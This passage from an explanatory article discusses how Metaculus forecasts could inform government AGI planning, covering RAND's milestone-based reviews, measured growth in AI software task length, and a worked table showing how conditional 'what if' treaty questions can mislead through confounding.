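Metaculus could supply the missing probabilities, but only indirectly. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, so forecasters couldn't divide a 100% probability among the five. They could more easily forecast the three levels of capability the scenarios are based on, if someone first defined what it means to match "most humans at most cognitive tasks".

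The RAND team also suggests choosing events in advance that would make a government review its plans, such as an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks without help. The team is wary of making such responses automatic, because people rarely agree on how much a milestone matters when it is reached.

Such a milestone can also arrive before anyone has planned for it. The Government Office for Science cites measurements in which the length of software task that AI completes about half the time grew from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, the tasks would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about October or November 2026, the year RAND published its advice. RAND acknowledges that many of the preparations it recommends won't be ready if AGI comes very soon.

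### The trouble with "what if" questions

Sarma and colleagues want more conditional questions, which ask how likely an event is if governments make different choices. Officials who know only that something has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether any policy would change that chance. Metaculus could ask, for example, how likely AGI is by 2035 if the United States and China sign a treaty limiting AI development, and if they don't.

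The answers are easy to misread, because the circumstances that lead to a treaty may also affect when AGI arrives. Suppose fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely, and fast progress makes governments more eager to sign.

| Progress in AI | Chance of a treaty | Chance of AGI by 2035 with a treaty | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Slow | 20% | 20% | 30% |
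| Overall | 40% | 57.5% | 50% |

The treaty makes AGI by 2035 less likely whether progress is fast or slow. But progress is fast in three quarters of the futures with a treaty, compared with one third of those without one. A perfectly accurate crowd would therefore give AGI by 2035 a higher chance with a treaty (57.5%) than without one (50%). An official who attributed the difference to the treaty would wrongly conclude that signing it would speed up AGI.

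Forecasters could avoid this by answering separately for fast and slow progress, but that splits one question into four, and Metaculus normally scores only the forecasts whose conditions come true. In this example, slow progress with a treaty has a 10% chance of happening, so nine times out of ten forecasters would earn no points for thinking carefully about that case. Metaculus could also ask shortly before the governments decide, when forecasters know most of what the negotiators know and a signature would reveal less about the pace of AI.
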